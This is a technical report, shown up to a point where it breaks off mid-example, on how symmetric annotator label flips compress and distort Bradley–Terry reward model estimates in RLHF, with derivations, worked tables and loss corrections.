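# How symmetric label noise distorts Bradley–Terry reward model estimates

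## Comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and two kinds of random error

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores behaviour, such as a language model's response to a prompt. A higher score should mean that people would like the response better. Developers train reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the learned reward replaces an objective that nobody knows how to write down. Annotators pick the better response in each pair, a reward model learns from their picks, and a second model then trains to produce responses that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to Atari games and simulated robots, with contractors comparing clips one to two seconds long. The paper used comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give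 in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning people's preferences.

Annotators sometimes record a comparison the wrong way round, for example by pressing the wrong key or forgetting which key stands for which response. Reward models are usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the frequency of choices into differences between rewards, so errors that shift the frequencies also shift the estimated differences.

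### From comparisons to rewards

R. Bradley and M. Terry described their model in 1952, unaware that Zermelo had introduced it in 1929, as Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, point out. Statisticians have used it to rank sports teams, chess players and animals in a dominance hierarchy. In preference learning it is now the predominant approach, according to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

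The model assumes that every response has a latent reward, a number that nobody observes directly. Take two responses a and b to the same prompt, and write Δ for the reward gap, the reward of a minus the reward of b. The probability that an annotator picks a is then

P(a beats b) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and very large gaps give nearly 100%. Solving the equation for the gap turns it into a recipe for measurement:

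Δ = log(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the probability p, with the natural logarithm.

Suppose 100 annotators compare a with b and 80 of them pick a. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so the estimated gap is log 4 ≈ 1.39. Suppose also that 75 out of 100 pick b over a third response c. Those odds are 3, so the gap is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The gaps add, so a lies log 12 ≈ 2.48 above c, which corresponds to odds of 12 to 1. The model predicts that about 92 annotators in 100 would pick a over c, although nobody has compared the two.

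In practice an optimiser finds the rewards by minimising a loss. For one comparison, the logistic loss is −log σ(d), where d is the estimated reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It is close to zero when the estimate strongly favours the response that the annotator chose, and it grows almost in proportion to the gap when the estimate strongly favours the other. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. For the 100 comparisons of a with b, with d now the estimated gap between them, the total loss is

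−80 log σ(d) − 20 log σ(−d).

Its derivative with respect to d is 100σ(d) − 80, which is zero where σ(d) = 0.8, that is, at d = log 4. The loss leads to the same answer as the log-odds formula. (Had all 100 annotators picked a, there would be no finite answer: the loss keeps falling as d grows.)

Pukdee and colleagues prove a more general version. With unlimited data, minimising this loss brings the predicted choice probabilities as close as the model allows to the probabilities of the recorded labels, even where those labels differ from what annotators meant to record. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged over the pairs in proportion to how often each occurs.

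The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so comparisons can determine only those differences. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences unchanged, and Zhao shows that the same holds for any constant, even one that varies from prompt to prompt. A single reward therefore means nothing by itself, but a reward 1.39 higher than another means that the model predicts odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, that the higher-reward response is preferred. Doubling all rewards would increase that difference to 2.77 and the predicted probability to 94%, which would no longer match the data. Comparisons therefore determine the scale of the rewards, provided that the randomness in people's choices has a fixed size.

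Most preference data has far fewer labels per pair than the example with 100 annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the model. In a public arena that ranked 130 language models, users supplied more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each language model took part in over 26,000 of them on average. In reward modelling, a response is usually compared with only one other response, once. Individual pairs therefore have no win frequencies of their own, and the network has to pool evidence across responses with similar features. Frequencies like 80 in 100 are still the right place to start because they show the population fit, which is the estimate a method approaches as the number of labels grows without limit. If that fit is distorted, more data of the same kind will not correct it.

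### Soft choice and temperature

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators sometimes choose the response with the lower latent reward. With a reward gap of 2.20, they do so 10% of the time. These choices make it possible to estimate the size of the gap, because if annotators always chose the better response, the labels would show only the order of the responses. This built-in randomness is called soft choice here.

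Sun and colleagues describe one way the Bradley–Terry formula can arise. Each annotator judges deterministically but adds a personal bias to the reward of each response. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across the population of annotators, the share of people who pick a is exactly σ(Δ). On this reading, the 20 people who picked b did so because their tastes differ from the average, not by mistake. Sun and colleagues add that placing the randomness in the comparison itself can give the same formula. Normally distributed biases give a slightly different curve, that of Thurstone's model.

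A temperature T controls how much randomness there is. It divides the gap before the gap becomes a probability:

P(a beats b) = σ(Δ / T).

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a simulated annotator who judges a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 but only 75% of the time at T = 2. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the reward gap is log 9 ≈ 2.20. Dividing this gap by T = 2 gives log 3 ≈ 1.10, which means odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The probability of choosing the better response approaches 50% as T grows and 100% as T shrinks towards zero.

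The formula depends only on the ratio Δ/T, so no set of comparisons can distinguish large rewards at a high temperature from small rewards at a low one. The usual convention is to set T = 1, which measures rewards in units of the annotators' own randomness.

Soft choice alone can make a large share of labels disagree with the true rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for true preferences and draws 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from those a strict comparison of rewards would have given, even though none had been flipped. If all the pairs had the same reward gap, a gap of about 0.68 would produce that figure. A high rate of disagreement between annotators and a gold standard is therefore weak evidence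 of recording errors, since a dataset with many close pairs would show it even without them.

### Flips

A flip happens after the annotator has chosen a, when the dataset records b instead. The flip rate ε is the probability of this, and it is below one half. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, models the two steps separately in its simulated teachers. The program first draws a choice from the Bradley–Terry formula and then reverses it with probability ε. One teacher draws its choices from the formula and never flips them, while another always chooses the behaviour with the higher reward and then flips one label in ten.

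Take ε = 0.1 and a pair for which annotators choose a 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 comparisons, 900 choices go to a, and flips turn 90 of these into labels for b. The other 100 choices go to b, and flips turn 10 of these into labels for a. The dataset ends up with 810 + 10 = 820 labels for a. In general,

P(label says a) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

This probability never exceeds 1 − ε, however large the gap becomes, whereas under soft choice alone it approaches 1. The table gives the share of labels that favour the worse response, computed from the formulas above.

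| True gap Δ | Soft choice, T = 1 | Soft choice, T = 2 | Soft choice at T = 1, then flips at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 31.5% |
| 2.20 | 10.0% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 10.0% |

At a gap of 4, doubling the temperature and flipping a tenth of the labels have almost the same effect, but at a gap of 8 their effects differ greatly. Jerdee and Newman, who include both kinds of error in one model of contests, describe a change of temperature as stretching the S-curve horizontally and a constant chance of an upset as squeezing it vertically, so that it levels off before it reaches 0 or 1. Evenly matched pairs don't help distinguish the two, because both leave the win probability at one half.

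### Answering at random

Many authors describe constant error in another way. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers uniformly at random, on the ground that people make mistakes at a constant rate which does not fade to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. If λ is the probability of a random answer, the label favours a with probability

λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(Δ).

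Setting ε = λ/2 in the formula for flips gives the same expression. To see why, suppose the annotator makes a choice and then, with probability λ, discards it and tosses a coin. Half of the tosses restore the original choice and half reverse it, so the label is reversed with probability λ/2. Random answering at rate λ therefore produces the same distribution of labels as flipping at rate λ/2, whatever the gap. Christiano and colleagues' assumption corresponds to a flip rate of 5%, and a flip rate of 10% is equivalent to answering one comparison in five at random. When every answer is random, the flip rate is one half and the labels carry no information.

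The factor of two is easy to miss when comparing figures from different fields. Jerdee and Newman call λ "luck" and treat a contest as sometimes a game of skill and sometimes a coin toss, so even an infinitely strong player loses with probability λ/2. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply the same formula to choices made by language models, which often refuse to decide hard ethical cases and may declare that they are picking at random. Psychologists who study perception call the same thing a lapse. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5% lapse rate, which limits correct answers to 97.5% on even the clearest stimulus. Lapses are easiest to identify on easy trials. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* warns that leaving them out of the fitted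 curve can bias the estimate of its slope, which corresponds to the scale of the rewards here.

Terminology in machine learning is looser. Aouad and colleagues use "preference noise" to mean only soft choice. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes two kinds of label flipping, one uniform and one that mostly affects close comparisons. The second kind comes from a temperature parameter and is what this report calls soft choice.

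Soft choice and flipping do not explain every inconsistency in preference data. Both assume a single latent reward, and in both the probability of a label favoring a rises steadily with the reward gap between a and b. A cycle in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a can then appear only by chance in a finite sample. Chawla and colleagues tested seven language models on four sets of comparisons and rejected the hypothesis of a single noisy ordering in nearly all cases. When the data mix several orderings, a flip rate does not correctly describe the inconsistency.

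Symmetric noise flips the label of every pair with the same probability, whichever response is truly preferred. Asymmetric noise flips labels more often in one direction, for instance towards the first or the longer response.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, standard practice assumes that the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, which includes soft choice but not flips. This leaves three questions: how flips at a constant rate affect the estimated rewards, whether the flips are detectable from the comparisons alone, and what changes when errors are more likely in one direction than the other.

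## How a constant flip rate compresses the reward gap of one pair

Suppose annotators compare two responses, a and b, so many times that sampling error is negligible, and noise flips a constant fraction ε of the labels. A Bradley–Terry fit estimates the reward gap as the log-odds of the share of labels that favor a. For any flip rate above zero, this estimate is too small, and the shortfall grows with the true gap.

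### The compressed gap

As the previous section showed, a label favours a with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ). To find the log-odds of this probability, write σ(Δ) as e^Δ / (1 + e^Δ), which puts both outcomes over one denominator:

P(label favours a) = ((1 − ε)e^Δ + ε) / (1 + e^Δ)

P(label favours b) = (εe^Δ + 1 − ε) / (1 + e^Δ).

The denominators cancel in the ratio, and its logarithm is the compressed gap:

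g(Δ) = log[((1 − ε)e^Δ + ε) / (εe^Δ + 1 − ε)].

For a true gap Δ of 2 and a flip rate of 0.1, the odds before flips are e^Δ ≈ 7.39. The odds after flips are (6.65 + 0.1) / (0.74 + 0.9) ≈ 4.12, so the gap shrinks from 2 to log 4.12 ≈ 1.42.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive the same pair of probabilities in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, but with a separate flip rate for each direction. Setting the two rates equal gives the formula above. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same logistic loss but trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also prove that the expected loss for one pair has a single minimum, at the log-odds of the recorded labels, so fitting gives g. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) had already pointed out in *Provably Robust DPO* that flips change the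 log-odds and so bias ordinary training.

The result has a simpler form in terms of the lead of a over b, meaning the share of labels for a minus the share for b. If annotators choose a with probability p, the lead before flips is 2p − 1. After flips it is

2(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1).

Flips therefore multiply the lead by exactly 1 − 2ε, whatever p is. Under the Bradley–Terry model the lead equals tanh(Δ/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The lead among the recorded labels equals tanh(g/2), because g is by definition their log-odds. Hence

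tanh(g/2) = (1 − 2ε) tanh(Δ/2).

If ε is below one half, g therefore has the same sign as Δ and rises whenever Δ rises, so symmetric flips can't reverse the estimated order of a single pair with unlimited labels. The identity also makes it easy to combine independent sources of error, since their factors multiply. If annotators mis-key 10% of labels and a faulty script later reverses a random 10%, the lead is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as it would be with a single flip rate of 18%. The combined rate is below 20% because the script flips some of the mis-keyed labels back.

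### Small gaps shrink in proportion, large gaps meet a ceiling

For small x, tanh x is close to x − x³/3, and its inverse is close to x + x³/3. Write k for 1 − 2ε. The lead after flips is then about k(Δ/2 − Δ³/24), and applying the inverse and doubling gives

g ≈ kΔ − kΔ³/12 + k³Δ³/12 = k[Δ − (1 − k²)Δ³/12].

Since 1 − k² = 4ε(1 − ε), this becomes

g ≈ (1 − 2ε)[Δ − ε(1 − ε)Δ³/3].

Weak preferences therefore shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2ε. The correction has no Δ² term, so it grows slowly at first as the gap widens. With ε = 0.1, the approximation is 0.8(Δ − 0.03Δ³), which gives 0.776 at a gap of 1 and agrees with the exact formula to three decimals. At a gap of 4, the approximation is too inaccurate to use, giving 1.66 when the exact value is 2.05.

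For large gaps, the terms with e^Δ dominate both halves of the fraction and g approaches the ceiling

log((1 − ε) / ε).

At a flip rate of 0.1, the estimated reward gap cannot exceed log 9 ≈ 2.20. Even if every annotator chooses a, one label in ten still goes to b, which limits the odds to 9 to 1. When the true gap Δ is large, the estimate falls short of this ceiling by roughly 8.9e^(−Δ), so each further unit of Δ reduces the shortfall by a factor of about 2.7.

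The table gives exact values for ε = 0.1. Its last column divides the true gap by the compressed gap.

| True gap Δ | Annotators choosing a | Labels favouring a | Compressed gap g | Δ/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.8% | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90.0% | 2.19 | 3.65 |
| unlimited | 100% | 90% | 2.20 | unlimited |

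Flips compress large gaps most because the log-odds scale stretches probabilities near 0 and 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to this property for a different reason: a small increase in a probability already close to 1 counts for as much as a large increase near one half. Going from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 raises the choice probability from 50% to 73%, while going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95.3% to 98.2%. Flips at a rate of 0.1 remove a fifth of both increases. The first unit of gap shrinks only to 0.78, but the unit from 3 to 4 shrinks to 0.21 because flips also move its probabilities down to between 86% and 89%, where the log-odds scale is much less stretched.

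When the true gap Δ equals the ceiling of 2.20, annotators choose the worse response 10% of the time, which equals the flip rate. For smaller gaps, most labels for the worse response come from annotators choosing it. For larger gaps, most come from flips, and the labels carry less and less information about the size of the gap as it grows.

Even rare flips can greatly compress large gaps. A flip rate of 1% shrinks small gaps by only 2%, but it imposes a ceiling of log 99 ≈ 4.60 and reduces a gap of 8 to 4.56. A flip rate of 25% halves small gaps and lowers the ceiling to log 3 ≈ 1.10. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-robust training method, cites studies that estimate 20% to 40% noise in preference data. If all of that noise were flips, the ceiling would range from 1.39 at 20% to 0.41 at 40%. But the estimate includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones, so part of it is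 probably soft choice, which imposes no ceiling.

The ceiling applies to the population fit, and in a small sample the estimate can easily exceed it. If a pair that every annotator judges the same way gets three labels and ε = 0.1, all three labels agree with probability 0.9³ ≈ 73%. When they agree, no finite reward gap minimises the loss for that pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the same problem for a true preference of 80% and a handful of labels. They add that reward models in practice underfit such unanimous pairs, partly because developers regularise them. A modest gap in a trained network may therefore have causes unrelated to flips.

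### When flips act like a temperature

A temperature T divides every gap by the same number, T. For any single pair, some temperature has the same effect as the flips. The last column of the table gives this equivalent temperature, Δ/g(Δ). If it were the same for all gaps, flips would be indistinguishable from a higher temperature, and the only damage would be a change of scale.

The equivalent temperature starts at 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 for a flip rate of 0.1. It rises slowly at first, staying within 10% of 1.25 up to a gap of about 1.75, where annotators choose the better response 85% of the time. It reaches 1.95 at a gap of 4 and then grows almost in proportion to the gap, because g has nearly stopped growing.

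Predicted label frequencies are another way to judge the approximation. If a temperature of 1.25 replaces flips at ε = 0.1, the model predicts that 69.0% of labels favour the better response for a gap of 1. The true figure is 68.5%, and detecting the difference would take thousands of labels. For a gap of 2, the prediction is 83.2% and the true figure is 80.5%. For a gap of 4, the prediction is 96.1% and the true figure is 88.6%, so a hundred or so labels on that one pair would usually be enough to detect the error.

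Treating flips as a temperature is a good approximation when nearly all pairs in a dataset have small gaps, as they often do when one language model samples both responses. In the simulated labels of Aouad and colleagues, annotators disagreed with the true order as often as they would if every pair had a gap of 0.68, and the equivalent temperature at that gap is 1.27. The approximation fails when a dataset also contains pairs with large gaps, such as a good answer against an empty one. A temperature preserves the ratios between gaps, so a gap of 4 would remain eight times as large as a gap of 0.5, but flips reduce that ratio to about five (2.05 against 0.40). A single set of rewards then has to fit gaps that have shrunk by different factors.

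Experiments that vary the temperature are informative about flips only for pairs with a small reward gap. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method for repairing a faulty reward function in a small gridworld, with simulated annotators at several temperatures. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 did not harm the results, but raising it to 2 did. When the reward gap is near zero, these temperatures have the same effect as flip rates of about 4.5% and 25%. For large gaps, the effects differ. At T = 2, a simulated annotator judges a pair with a gap of 8 correctly 98% of the time, whereas an annotator at T = 1 with a 25% flip rate would be correct 75% of the time.

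### Averaging signed labels instead of fitting log-odds

Some learning methods don't compute log-odds. They score each comparison as +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins, then average the scores. The expected average is a's win probability minus b's, so a constant flip rate ε multiplies it by exactly 1 − 2ε, whatever the reward gap.

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves this for a reinforcement learning method that receives comparisons and no rewards. Several attempts at a task begin from the same state, and the method credits each action with the average result of comparing what followed it with what happened in the other attempts. Yu's true labels contain no soft choice: before flips, the better attempt always wins. Flips that are independent of the size of the difference then scale the expected update by 1 − 2ε and leave its direction alone. (The calculation with the lead shows that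 the same factor applies to signed labels from soft choice.)

A larger step size could make up for the exact scaling of the average update, but the random scatter does not shrink along with the average, because each label is still +1 or −1. In Yu's experiments with LunarLander, a simulated landing task, independent flips at a rate of 25% halved the expected update. The average return over ten training runs fell from 262 to 70, with wide variation between runs. A second version of the method also trains a critic, which predicts the result of a comparison from the two starting situations, and subtracts that prediction from the label. With the critic, the return was 259 under the same flips and 258 without them. Yu proves that the critic does not change the expected update, so halving the update can't explain the drop by itself, and the extra scatter is the likelier cause.

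Yu also tested errors at the same overall rate but mostly between attempts of nearly equal quality, which is how soft choice behaves. Even without the critic, the return fell only from 262 to 258. Errors in clear-cut comparisons were far more harmful than errors in close ones.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), also avoids log-odds. IPO trains a language model directly on comparisons. It aims for a particular difference between two responses in how much training changes their log-probabilities. The target for that difference is

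(average win rate of a − average win rate of b) / β,

where β is the KL coefficient, the weight of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Flips turn every win probability p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The constant ε drops out of the difference, and the target shrinks by exactly 1 − 2ε. With win rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and β = 0.1, the target falls from 4 to 3.2 at a flip rate of 0.1, and raising β to 0.125 would have had the same effect. Constant flips thus do change IPO's solution, but only in the way that a stronger penalty would.

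This exactness holds for win rates, which are not reward gaps. Raising a choice probability from 90% to 99% adds 0.09 to a win rate but 2.40 to a Bradley–Terry gap. A developer who needs to know how much better one response is than another still needs the log-odds, which label noise compresses unevenly.

### Building the error rate into the fit

An alternative is to keep the log-odds and tell the fitting procedure to expect errors. Christiano and colleagues did so in 2017. They built their assumption of 10% random answers, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 0.05, into the predicted probability that a label favours a:

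0.05 + 0.9σ(d),

where d is the estimated gap. The log-odds of the labels then have a ceiling of log(0.95/0.05) = log 19 ≈ 2.94.

That ceiling applies to the labels, not the rewards. Suppose 90% of the labels for a pair favour a. An ordinary fit returns log 9 ≈ 2.20. Under the random-answer assumption, the fit solves 0.05 + 0.9σ(d) = 0.9, which gives σ(d) = 0.944 and d = log 17 ≈ 2.83. If the assumed rate is right, the estimate approaches the true gap without compression. The assumption also limits the loss from a single bad label. When the model's reward for a is 8 higher than for b but the label favours b, the ordinary loss is about 8. With the assumption, it is at most −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0, so one wrong label does much less to shrink a large, well-supported gap.

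It is unclear how much this assumption helped. Christiano and colleagues list it among several modifications they found useful in early experiments. They refer readers to ablations, which remove one component at a time, but none of these removes the assumption of random answers. They also rescale the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the policy, which would cancel any uniform shrinkage, so only the uneven part of the compression could have affected the result.

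Models with a constant rate of random answers are still in use. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) study language models that play games in which private and collective interests conflict. Their model of the players' choices includes occasional lapses that don't depend on the value of the options, and they estimate the lapse rate together with the preferences. They argue that without such a term, faulty decision-making can show up in the fit as a difference in what the player values.

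Chowdhury and colleagues correct the loss rather than the predicted probability. For each comparison, they take (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) times the loss of the recorded label and subtract ε/(1 − 2ε) times the loss of the opposite label. At a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 1.125 and 0.125. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on labels without flips, so for a single pair this average is smallest at the true gap.

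A "conservative" loss that practitioners had already tried, a form of label smoothing, adds the loss of the opposite label instead of subtracting it. It weights the observed label's loss by 1 − ε and the opposite label's by ε. In expectation this is the same as flipping the labels a second time at rate ε, so the lead shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2ε)² instead of 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, a true gap of 2, which flips alone compress to 1.42, becomes 1.07. Smoothing therefore makes the compression worse, though it may still help a network that would otherwise memorise bad labels.

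Any such correction requires the flip rate, which Chowdhury and colleagues treat as known in their theory and tune by cross-validation in practice. It also requires precise label frequencies for lopsided pairs. With ε = 0.1, raising the share of labels for a from 60% to 61% increases the corrected gap from 0.51 to 0.56, while raising it from 88% to 89% increases the gap from 3.66 to 4.37. At 90%, the corrected gap is infinite.

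## Fitting one set of scores to many compressed gaps

A reward model gives each response a single score, and the differences between scores have to match the labels for all pairs at once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is possible without flips because the true reward gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Flips break this additivity because they shrink large gaps by a larger proportion than small ones. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise that depends on which pairs annotators compared.

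### Why compressed gaps do not add up

Take true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with a flip rate of 0.1. The compression formula turns a gap of 1 into 0.776, so the A–B and B–C labels together imply a gap of 1.55 between A and C. But the A–C labels have log-odds of g(2) = 1.42, so no set of scores can match all three pairs.

The same conflict arises for any three responses with different rewards. Write m(Δ) = g(Δ)/Δ for the multiplier that flips apply to a gap. It is the inverse of the equivalent temperature, so it falls as the gap widens. For two positive gaps x and y,

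g(x) + g(y) = x·m(x) + y·m(y) > x·m(x + y) + y·m(x + y) = g(x + y).

Two short steps therefore always add up to more than one long step. For small gaps, the cubic approximation to g puts the excess at about

(1 − 2ε)ε(1 − ε)xy(x + y).

With ε = 0.1, the excess is approximately 0.072xy(x + y). This gives 0.018 for two steps of 0.5 and 0.144 for two steps of 1, where the exact figure is 0.137. Two steps of 4 are too large for the approximation, and their exact excess is 1.90.

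*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) identifies additive log-odds as an implicit assumption of the Elo system, which estimates Bradley–Terry scores for chess players by updating them after each game. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test of this assumption. The test uses the comparison graph, whose points are responses and whose links are the pairs that annotators compared. For each closed loop, the test adds the log-odds of the links, changing the sign when a step goes from the worse response to the better. If the graph is connected, a set of scores can match every link if and only if every loop sums to zero. In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.776 + 0.776 − 1.416 = 0.137, so no exact fit exists.

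A graph without loops passes this test whatever the labels are. This is a weakness of sparse data, because the scores can then match every label frequency perfectly and still be in the wrong order.

### What the fit returns instead

Pukdee and colleagues proved that the population fit is the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the recorded label frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. This is because the expected loss for a pair equals its KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the scores. The result holds for any source of comparisons, so it covers flipped labels too.

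Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a condition that is easier to use. At the best fit, the predicted number of wins for each response equals its recorded number of wins. Suppose annotators compare the three pairs in the example equally often. By symmetry B lies halfway between A and C, so call each of the two fitted steps s. A beats B in 68.5% of the labels and C in 80.5%, and the condition for A is

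σ(s) + σ(2s) = 0.685 + 0.805.

The solution is s ≈ 0.736. The fitted scores understate the two short gaps (0.736 against compressed gaps of 0.776) and overstate the long one (1.47 against 1.42). The predicted label shares are off by less than one percentage point on every pair.

When all log-odds are small, Xing proves, this solution is close to a weighted least-squares fit. The scores then minimise

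Σ w (ℓ − d)²,

where the sum runs over compared pairs, w is the share of comparisons that a pair receives, ℓ is the log-odds of its labels and d is the difference between its two scores. For three equally weighted pairs, least squares divides the excess of 0.137 equally. Each short gap gives up 0.046 and the long gap gains 0.046, which makes the steps 0.731. The approximation is good here even though the largest log-odds is above 1.

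More labels move the estimate toward this compromise rather than the truth. Pukdee and colleagues checked this with a small network and two synthetic sources of comparisons that had the same best-fitting rewards. The first source followed the Bradley–Terry model and the second did not. As the number of comparisons from the second source rose from 128 to about 131,000, the typical error relative to the best-fitting rewards fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas with the first source it fell to 2.8.

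The fitted scores depend on how comparisons are weighted across pairs as well as on the labels. With the same responses and flip rate, the fit puts A 1.55 above C if annotators compare only A–B and B–C, but 1.42 above C if they compare only A–B and A–C. The estimated gap between B and C also shrinks from 0.776 to 0.639. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove more generally in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever log-odds fail to add up, at least two ways of choosing the pairs lead to different final scores. Their proof uses trees, which are connected graphs without loops. On a tree, only one path joins any two responses, and the fitted difference between them is the sum of the log-odds along that path.

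### Unequal attention and a three-item reversal

Xing's own subject is attention. Some differences between responses are easy to notice, while others take careful reading, so annotators may choose almost at random between two responses of very different quality. In Xing's model the log-odds of a label are

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where β is an attention multiplier that can differ from pair to pair and η is a default tendency, for example towards the first response. If β is the same for all pairs and η is zero, attention only rescales the rewards. If β varies, the loop sums are generally not zero.

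Symmetric flips fit this template with η = 0 and β = g(Δ)/Δ. At ε = 0.1, the multiplier β falls from 0.78 for a gap of 1 to 0.27 for a gap of 8. A single flip rate therefore has the same effect on the labels as annotators who pay less attention to more clear-cut comparisons. Such behavior would be odd, but the fit cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives only the labels.

Xing gives an example in which unequal attention reverses a ranking. The true rewards are again 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Annotators barely notice that A is better than the other two, so the log-odds of preferring A are a small number s against both B and C. They easily notice that B is better than C, and the log-odds there are 5s. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. With equal numbers of comparisons, however, least squares puts A at 2.67s and B at 3.33s above C, so B ranks first even though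 A is better. Xing also solved the exact equations for s = 0.4 and found the same order, so the reversal does not require s to be tiny.

Bertrand and colleagues described a family of three-player games with this structure. The first player beats each of the other two with probability γ, slightly above one half, and the second beats the third with a high probability δ. They computed Elo scores over a grid of γ and δ values and found a wide region in which the second player scores higher than the first.

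Flips at a constant rate can't produce these reversals. The gaps A–B and B–C are both 1 in Xing's example, so flips would give them the same log-odds rather than s and 5s. More generally, when every pair has the same number of comparisons, a constant flip rate never changes the order of the fitted scores.

### Why balanced comparisons preserve the order

Suppose annotators compare all pairs among N responses equally often. Let the win total W of a response be the sum, over the other N − 1 responses, of the probability that annotators choose it. Flips turn each probability p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so the recorded win total is

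W′ = (N − 1)ε + (1 − 2ε)W.

This is the same increasing linear map for every response, so flips do not change the order of the win totals. In the three-response example, the totals change from 1.61, 1.00 and 0.39 to 1.49, 1.00 and 0.51.

It remains to show that fitted scores follow win totals. At the best fit, recorded wins equal predicted wins, so for a response i with fitted score r_i,

W′_i = Σ σ(r_i − r_j), summed over all j other than i.

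Add one half to both sides. Since σ(0) = ½, this amounts to including the response itself in the sum:

W′_i + ½ = F(r_i), where F(t) = Σ σ(t − r_j), summed over all N responses.

F is the same function for every response and rises with t, so a response with a higher recorded win total has a higher fitted score. The true rewards satisfy the same kind of equation with the true win totals, so the responses have the same order by true reward, by win total before or after flips, and by fitted score.

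*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the second half of this argument through several rediscoveries back to Zermelo. In voting theory, ranking candidates by how often they win against the others is called the Borda rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the result for RLHF and shows that it still holds when the loss penalizes large scores. Neither these results nor the linear map requires annotators' choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators disagree in complicated ways, a balanced fit may rank responses in a debatable order, but symmetric flips will not alter that order.

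Comparisons can also be balanced in a weaker sense than equal counts. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove that scores rank items in the same order as their average win rates whenever the probability of comparing two items is the product of a frequency for each item. Some responses may then appear far more often than others, as long as all of them face opponents drawn from the same pool. Sampling both responses independently from one language model meets this condition. Symmetric noise changes an average win rate p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, just as it changes a single probability.

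The win totals also explain Xing's reversal. In the notation of Bertrand and colleagues, the first player's total is 2γ and the second player's is 1 − γ + δ, so the fit reverses them exactly when 3γ < 1 + δ. With s = 0.4, γ is 0.599 and δ is 0.881, so the condition holds (1.80 against 1.88). Tang and colleagues describe the property that rules out such reversals, strong stochastic transitivity, under which a better item does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Xing's example violates it because B does better than A against C. Flips at one constant rate preserve the property because they don't change the order of the probabilities.

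### A reversal with four responses

The proof fails when different responses face different opponents. Consider four responses with true rewards

C = 0, D = 1.9, B = 3.8, A = 4,

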